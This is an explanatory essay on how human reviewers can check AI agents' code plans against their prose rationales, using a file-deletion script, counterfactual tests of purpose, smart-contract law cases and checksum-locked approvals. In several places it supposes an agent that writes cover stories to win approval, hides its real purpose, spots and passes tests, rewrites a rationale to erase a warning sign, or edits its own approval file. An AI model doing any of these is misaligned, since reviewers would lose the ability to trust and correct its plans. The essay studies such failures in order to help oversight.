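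The critics also have to be independent. Drexler allows the same kind of model to fill every role, sometimes with only a different prompt. But two copies of one model may both treat old exports as worthless, and the second would then approve the first one's mistake. It seems safer to use critics from different developers and to give them information the planner didn't select.

### Where the reviewer has to trust the planner

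The argument works as long as the reviewer can judge the plan's content for herself. She can measure disk use and test for archive copies. But suppose the agent writes that nobody will need quick access to these files this winter. It may have spent an hour reading the company's correspondence first, and she can't repeat all that work or see the future. By Bayes' rule, how far she should believe the claim depends on how much more likely the agent is to make it when it is true than when it is false.

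Say that before reading the rationale she thought the claim 60% likely to be true. A careful and sincere agent might make it in 90% of the cases where it is true and 10% of those where it is false. The claim then multiplies her odds by nine, and she should now be about 93% confident. An agent that writes whatever will get its script approved would make the claim just as often when it is false. In that case the claim is worth nothing, and she should stay at 60%. (The numbers are invented.)

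Distant effects raise the same difficulty. The script only deletes a billing file from a server, but forty customers may never get their money back as a result. To notice this, the reviewer would have to know what is in each of thousands of files and who might have opened it. If the agent has read the files and she hasn't, she approves the script partly on the assumption that the agent would have told her about anything important.

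Drexler's conditions reduce the possible loss. The operator could delete the files in monthly batches, for example, and stop if anyone complains. But a complaint may come long after the deletion, or never come if the people affected don't know what they have lost.

### Claims to test

A reviewer can start by reading the rationale as a list of claims from a stranger. She crosses out every sentence she can't confirm without the agent's help and considers whether she would still approve the plan. She can check most of the specimen rationale against the server, the archive or what other people tell her. She can't check "Nobody will need quick access to these files this winter" in any of these ways, so if her approval depends on that sentence, she needs another source for it or a plan with less at stake.

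Researchers have tested parts of this approach. Requiring a quotation for every action exposed many misleading governance proposals, and trial runs can expose false predictions. The crossing-out has only been proposed. It shows the reviewer how much she is relying on the agent's word, but it won't reveal a hidden purpose.

Next, she can give a second AI system the script without the rationale, the comments or any telling names, and ask what purposes it might serve. She should also ask whether any part of the script would be unnecessary for each purpose. If the rationale claims a 90-day limit on personal data, but the second system answers "to free disk space" because the command selects files by when they were last accessed, she can ask the agent to explain the difference. The second system can only name the most typical purposes, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the rationale is insincere.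 A match is even weaker evidence, because a deliberate cover story would also fit the script. The most useful result would be an operation that the stated purpose doesn't explain, such as a line that treats one billing file differently from the rest.

This step is also a proposal, and the closest tests measured other things. Clover rebuilt descriptions from code, but it did so to check whether they were accurate. Some of the false commit messages in CodeFuse-CommitEval gave the wrong purpose, and models often missed these, but each model saw the message along with the code.

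### If the purpose were already met

The reviewer can also find out what the agent would do if it already had what it says it wants. This idea comes from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024). In the paper's first, informal definition, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for it, were that action guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still start the fire if her car were going to burn anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

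Ward and colleagues also give a version that depends only on behaviour. Leaving out some technical conditions, it compares two choices:

```
choice(as things are)  ≠  choice(outcome guaranteed)
```

If the choices differ, the outcome was at least part of the reason. To try this on the deletion plan, the operator gives the agent the same request on a copy of the server with the same old files but a larger disk that is only 60% full. An agent whose goal is to keep disk use below 80% should report that there is nothing to do. If it submits the deletion script again, disk space was not its reason, or at least not one that the plan depended on. The test can't show whether the agent is hiding another purpose or just writes this command whenever it sees old files.

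Asking the agent what it *would* do is quicker, but it produces only another statement to check. The copy produces a second script.

Ward and colleagues applied their definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The trained agent ran there and collected it every time, so anyone watching would have thought its goal was the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route to collect them.

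They also tried a few prompts on GPT-4. The model told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew an aspirin if he wasn't allergic, so part of the reason for its first answer had been to get him help. These demonstrations covered only a game and a handful of conversations, and none tested an agent that was hiding its real purpose. Such an agent, if it recognised the test, could respond as its stated purpose would suggest, so a pass is weak evidence against deliberate deceit.

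People and agents can also have several reasons at once. If the agent wanted both to free disk space and to get rid of the billing file, and neither reason was enough alone, it would drop the plan on the emptier disk and appear sincere. To detect the second reason, the operator would have to prepare another copy, with the disk full but the billing file already gone, and see whether the plan changes. She would think to do this only if she already suspected that the file mattered to the agent.

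One of the GPT-4 examples shows how the test can mislead. The model translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the extra sentence may have helped the model recognize what the text was about, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. An operator who tells the agent that "disk use is no longer a problem" might likewise change more than she meant to, for instance by suggesting that the company no longer cares about old files. It is safer to change the disk on the copy and leave the request as it was.

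## Settling a mismatch and keeping the two texts in step

If a rationale and a script disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The deletion plan started with two such mismatches. The script deleted 800 audit logs that the rationale didn't mention, and it didn't produce the list of deleted files that the rationale described. A reviewer who finds a mismatch can reject the plan or have the agent correct the script or the rationale.

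### Which text is wrong

Reading the two texts again won't settle the matter. The reviewer has to compare both with something else, such as the operator's request or the company's rules. The operator asked for disk use below 80% and said nothing about audit logs, which the company may have to keep for years, so the script is wrong to delete them. The script is also at fault over the missing list, because the reviewer may have been willing to approve the deletion partly on the strength of that safeguard. The agent can correct both errors in the command:

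```
find . -type f ! -path './audit/*' -atime +90 \
  -exec test -e /archive/{} \; -delete -print >> /var/log/deleted-exports.txt
```

The new `-path` test spares the audit logs. `-print` comes after `-delete`, so the list includes only files that `find` has removed. But the rationale now gives the wrong number of files, because the command can delete at most 11,600 of the original 12,400. Whenever the agent corrects one text, it has to reread the other.

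Sometimes only the rationale needs correcting, as when the agent added the test for archive copies and its predicted number of files went out of date. Nobody wanted to delete the 310 files that had no archive copies, so the script was right.

Which text to correct can also depend on the purpose, as with the small discrepancy in the 90-day limit. If the company wants to free disk space, the agent can change "more than 90 days" to "at least 91 days" in the prose. If the 90 days come from a promise to customers, the script has to change.

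If the reviewer would have approved the script had the rationale described it correctly, correcting the prose is enough. Otherwise, she should ask what the error shows about the rest of the plan. An agent that mistook audit logs for customer exports may have misunderstood other directories too. She should reject the plan if the agent has misunderstood the purpose, or if nobody can tell her which of the two texts the operator wanted. She should also treat a heavily repaired script as a new plan, since her earlier checks covered a different script.

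### The cheapest repair

An agent can always remove a mismatch by rewriting the prose, because any script can be described accurately. Adding "and 800 audit logs" to a sentence takes a second, and nobody has to repeat the trial run. Correcting the script takes longer and can introduce new faults. When the mismatch is a wrong number in the prose, rewriting the prose is the right repair.

For the audit logs, rewriting the rationale to match the script would be the worst fix. The mismatch was the reviewer's only sign that something was wrong, and the new sentence would remove that sign and leave the error. The rationale may also be the only record of the operator's wishes outside the code, and once the agent has rewritten it, it can't reveal a fault in the script. An agent with the instruction "make the rationale match the script" will probably do this.

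It would be safer to let the agent correct descriptions and numbers but leave the purpose and the limits to the user. The reviewer should also see each old sentence beside its replacement. Changing "deletes customer exports" to "deletes customer exports and audit logs" adds only three words, but the new sentence describes a plan she would have refused.

### When the code has priority

A mismatch found before the run takes some time to resolve. If it is found afterwards, the files are already gone, and people may disagree about what the reviewer approved. Similar disputes have arisen over smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions automatically, often on a blockchain.

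The best-known case concerns The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. More than 11,000 people put over $150 million into it. According to Porter Wright's *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity*, they agreed that the code set out the fund's terms, that explanations on its website did not modify them, and that in any conflict "The DAO's code controls". In June somebody exploited the contract to take a large amount of ether, Ethereum's currency. The investors had not meant to allow this, but under the terms their intentions did not count.

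Many of them still wanted the money back. The proposed remedy was a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's own rules that takes effect only for those who install the new software. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that "no decision is the right one" and that no single body could make the decision. Five days later Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, announced that the fork had moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, which was already repaying investors. About 85% of the miners, who run the computers that add new blocks, had switched to the new version.

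Buterin describes the fork as a single "irregular state change" that transferred the ether, although Fortune (2016) called it a full rollback of the malicious transactions. The fork overrode the result without correcting The DAO's code or its explanations.

Critics warned that people would stop believing a blockchain's records were permanent. A minority, about 15% according to *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021), carried on with the unaltered chain and named it Ethereum Classic. Their declaration of independence defends a blockchain free from "censorship, fraud or third party interference".

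Giving the code priority protects anyone who can read it, because nobody can later appeal to an unwritten understanding or a friendlier explanation. It harms people who relied on the explanation. The rule is also hard to keep when the losses are large, as the fork showed. In *The Limits of Code Deference*, Hinkes (2021) asks whether such ventures can bind their users to always accept the code's outcome and never challenge it in court.

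Some American states have since given code priority by law. Under the *Wyoming Statutes*, a DAO's smart contract generally overrides its articles of organization, the document that founds the company. The same law requires that people be able to update the contract, which would have helped the investors in 2016. New Hampshire's *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2024), in force since July 2025, requires plain-language bylaws that accurately reflect the code, but it also makes the software "paramount" in determining what the bylaws mean. A member who can't read code therefore has a right to an accurate description, but may lose a dispute if that description is wrong.

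This rule works badly for code plans. If the first deletion script had run, the operator would have had to accept the loss of the audit logs, even though the agent wrote both texts and only the agent could easily have made them agree.

### Asking why the programmer did it

The dispute in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) arose on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine, whose own program made almost all the standing offers that kept trading going. In April 2017 the company made a routine change to some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to this program, which could then no longer read prices from other exchanges. Few offers were left on the exchange. The exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

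That price came from a program belonging to B2C2, another trading firm. Maxime Boonen, who had designed nearly all of it, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The prose was inconsistent too. Quoine described a filled order as irreversible in its user agreement, but said in a risk statement on its website that it might cancel a trade at an "aberrant value". The court found no term that entitled Quoine to cancel.

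Quoine also argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that Boonen had set his price to profit from such mistakes. Both firms' programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), and no person had known about the trades in advance. The majority therefore examined what the programmer had known and intended. One of its questions would suit any plan written as code: "if the algorithm was programmed to produce a particular output, why was this done?"

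Boonen answered that his software needed some price to work with when the exchange had no offers. The trial judge also accepted that the price was meant to protect B2C2 if a trade took place in such conditions, and that Boonen had thought this unlikely. The contracts stood because he had not set a trap, and B2C2 lost only a separate claim for breach of trust.

The majority used Boonen's reasons to decide whether a mistake had undone the contracts, not to interpret the code. It had already concluded that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. So the case doesn't establish that a programmer's purpose prevails over the code. It offers some protection against a programmer who deliberately writes code to exploit other people's errors, while letting honest traders rely on automatic deals.

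The drawback is that somebody has to find out what the programmer was thinking. Boonen could give evidence in person. If an agent wrote the script, the operator may have replaced the model by the time anyone asks. Even if the model is still available, a new explanation from it could be one it came up with only afterwards. A rationale written and dated before the run would be better evidence, though it may not have been sincere.

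The majority extended the inquiry beyond the time of programming, up to when the programs made the contract, because somebody might discover a mistake later and let the program run on to profit from it. The same principle makes sense for scripts that run every night. An operator who learns that the access times are no longer accurate can't excuse the next deletion by pointing to what she believed when she approved the script.

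### What the code would mean to a reasonable coder

Courts in England and Wales normally ask what a contract's words would mean to a reasonable person who knew the background. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, adapts this test to code in *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021). It would ask what a reasonable person who knows the programming language would think the code told the computer to do. It rejects asking what the code means to a working computer, because the code would then mean whatever it made the computer do, and nobody could argue that it had gone wrong.

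In its example, a program is supposed to transfer 10 ether from Bob to Alice every week, but an unforeseen upgrade to the programming language makes it transfer only 5 in week three. If the code means whatever it does when run, Alice has no complaint. If it means what a reasonable coder would understand it to mean, she can at least argue that Bob owes her 5 more.

The Commission also wants courts to consider context, and cites a tax case. A taxpayer, Mr Tooth, had entered a loss in the wrong box of his return and explained this in a space for comments. The tax authority's computer could read the boxes but not the comments, so the authority argued that the comments didn't count. The Supreme Court disagreed and read the return as a whole. The case shows why text that a computer ignores may still matter to what a document means. But the Court limited its ruling to documents in ordinary language,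 so the case doesn't settle how a court would treat a rationale beside a script.

The test would work well in a case where the server had stopped recording access times. A reasonable coder would say that `-atime +90` tells the computer to select files that nobody has opened for at least 91 days. If the script deleted a report that somebody had read that morning, the script's effect would differ from its meaning, and the report's owner would have grounds for complaint. But the coder couldn't tell from the command whether the company wanted to free disk space or to keep a promise about personal data.

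The test also requires an expert, because a dictionary of the programming language is not enough. Arya (2021) explains in *Law Commission’s Work on Smart Legal Contracts* that the expert has to describe what whole combinations of instructions do, since a judge could know what every term means and still not understand the program. The test is also unlikely to work for low-level code that no person can read, and the Commission accepts that such code simply means what it does.

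Parties can avoid much of this by deciding in advance. DLA Piper's *Law Commission's advice on smart legal contracts* (2022) lists the points that the Commission suggests they settle, including:

- whether the code defines the obligations or only carries them out
- whether code or prose prevails if they conflict
- whether comments in the code count as terms
- who bears the loss from bugs, wrong data and upgrades

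An operator could settle the same points for code plans in a few sentences. The executor would run only the script, but approval would cover only the behaviour that the rationale describes. If somebody found a mismatch before the run, the executor would wait. If somebody found it afterwards, the undescribed effects would count as unapproved, and whoever runs the agent would have to correct them as far as possible. This would give the agent's owner a reason to insist on complete descriptions, but it would also cause arguments about vague ones, since "clears old files" could describe almost any deletion.

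No such rule can restore a file. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law* similarly notes that a court can award damages when code fails to do what was promised in prose, but that it is unclear how anyone would undo a transaction on a ledger that can't be changed.

### How the texts drift apart

Even if both texts are right when approved, they may soon disagree. An agent may repair a failed script without updating the rationale, or tidy a sentence in the rationale and change its meaning.

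The texts can also become wrong when nobody edits either one. In the example of Alice and Bob, the program stayed the same but its language changed. At Quoine, the program that made the offers was unchanged, but it relied on passwords that no longer worked.

Keeping a description current takes work. LexDAO (2022), a group concerned with the law of DAOs, objected to a proposal that organizers in Wyoming describe their algorithmic management in plain English. It pointed out that they might need a lawyer who could read smart contracts, and that the extent of the algorithmic management could change later. For a short script, the agent can do most of this work, but a person still has to read the result.

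### One version, one approval

The simplest safeguard is to treat the script and the rationale as a single version. The reviewer approves both together, and a change to either ends the approval. A checksum can enforce this. It is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file produces a different one:

```
# the reviewer, at approval
sha256sum clean_exports.sh rationale.md > approved.sha256

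# the executor, before every run
sha256sum --check --status approved.sha256 && sh clean_exports.sh
```

The agent must not be able to edit `approved.sha256`, or it could approve its own changes. eosDAC, a blockchain organisation, uses a similar method for its membership terms. New members submit a checksum of the terms they have agreed to, and the smart contract admits them only if that checksum matches the one for the latest terms.

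Renewing an approval needn't take as long as the first review. The reviewer can look at what changed in one text and ask whether the other should have changed too. If the agent has rewritten five lines of the script and none of the rationale, she should find out why. The rule will sometimes hold up a job over a spelling correction, which is annoying, but she can clear it in a moment.

Checksums can't detect a change on the server, so somebody also has to record what the script does next to what the agent predicted.

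### The deletion script, six months later

Suppose the operator approves the repaired script to run every night. The approved script includes a test that stops it unless Linux is keeping access times normally. Six months later, an administrator mounts the volume with `noatime` to reduce disk writes. Both files are unchanged, so their checksums still match, but the script stops at its test that night and every night after. The exports keep arriving, and when disk use reaches 82%, the operator asks the agent to get the clean-up working again.

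The agent can do that by deleting the line with the test. The checksum no longer matches, so the executor will not run the script until the reviewer approves the new version. The agent also updates the rationale, changing its description of the exports that the script deletes from "that nobody has opened for more than 90 days" to "whose recorded access time is more than 90 days old".

The new sentence is accurate, and a reviewer who saw only that version might well approve it. A reviewer who compared it with the old sentence would see that the script no longer protects files that people are using. If a file was last opened 80 days before the administrator's change, the script would delete it 11 days after the change, even if someone had used it every day since. Within 91 days of the change, the script would delete nearly every archived export that was on the volume at the time, however often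 people opened it.

If she approved it anyway, the monthly record might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Predicted | Month 5 | Month 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk use | below 80% | 77% | 70% |
| Requests for archive copies | fewer than 10 | 6 | 140 |

Month 9 is the best so far by the plan's main target. Only the second row shows that people are losing files they need, and that row exists only because somebody thought to predict an unwelcome effect.

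The operator still wants people to keep their working files, so the reviewer should refuse the new version and leave the old sentence alone. The administrator can turn access times back on, but the script has to wait another 91 days for the server's record to cover the whole period that the command tests. The nightly exports need room in the meantime. The old rationale helps here too, since it records that the agent rejected a new disk because delivery would take three weeks. That was a good reason when the exports were running out of room that week, but the company has since had six months to order one.
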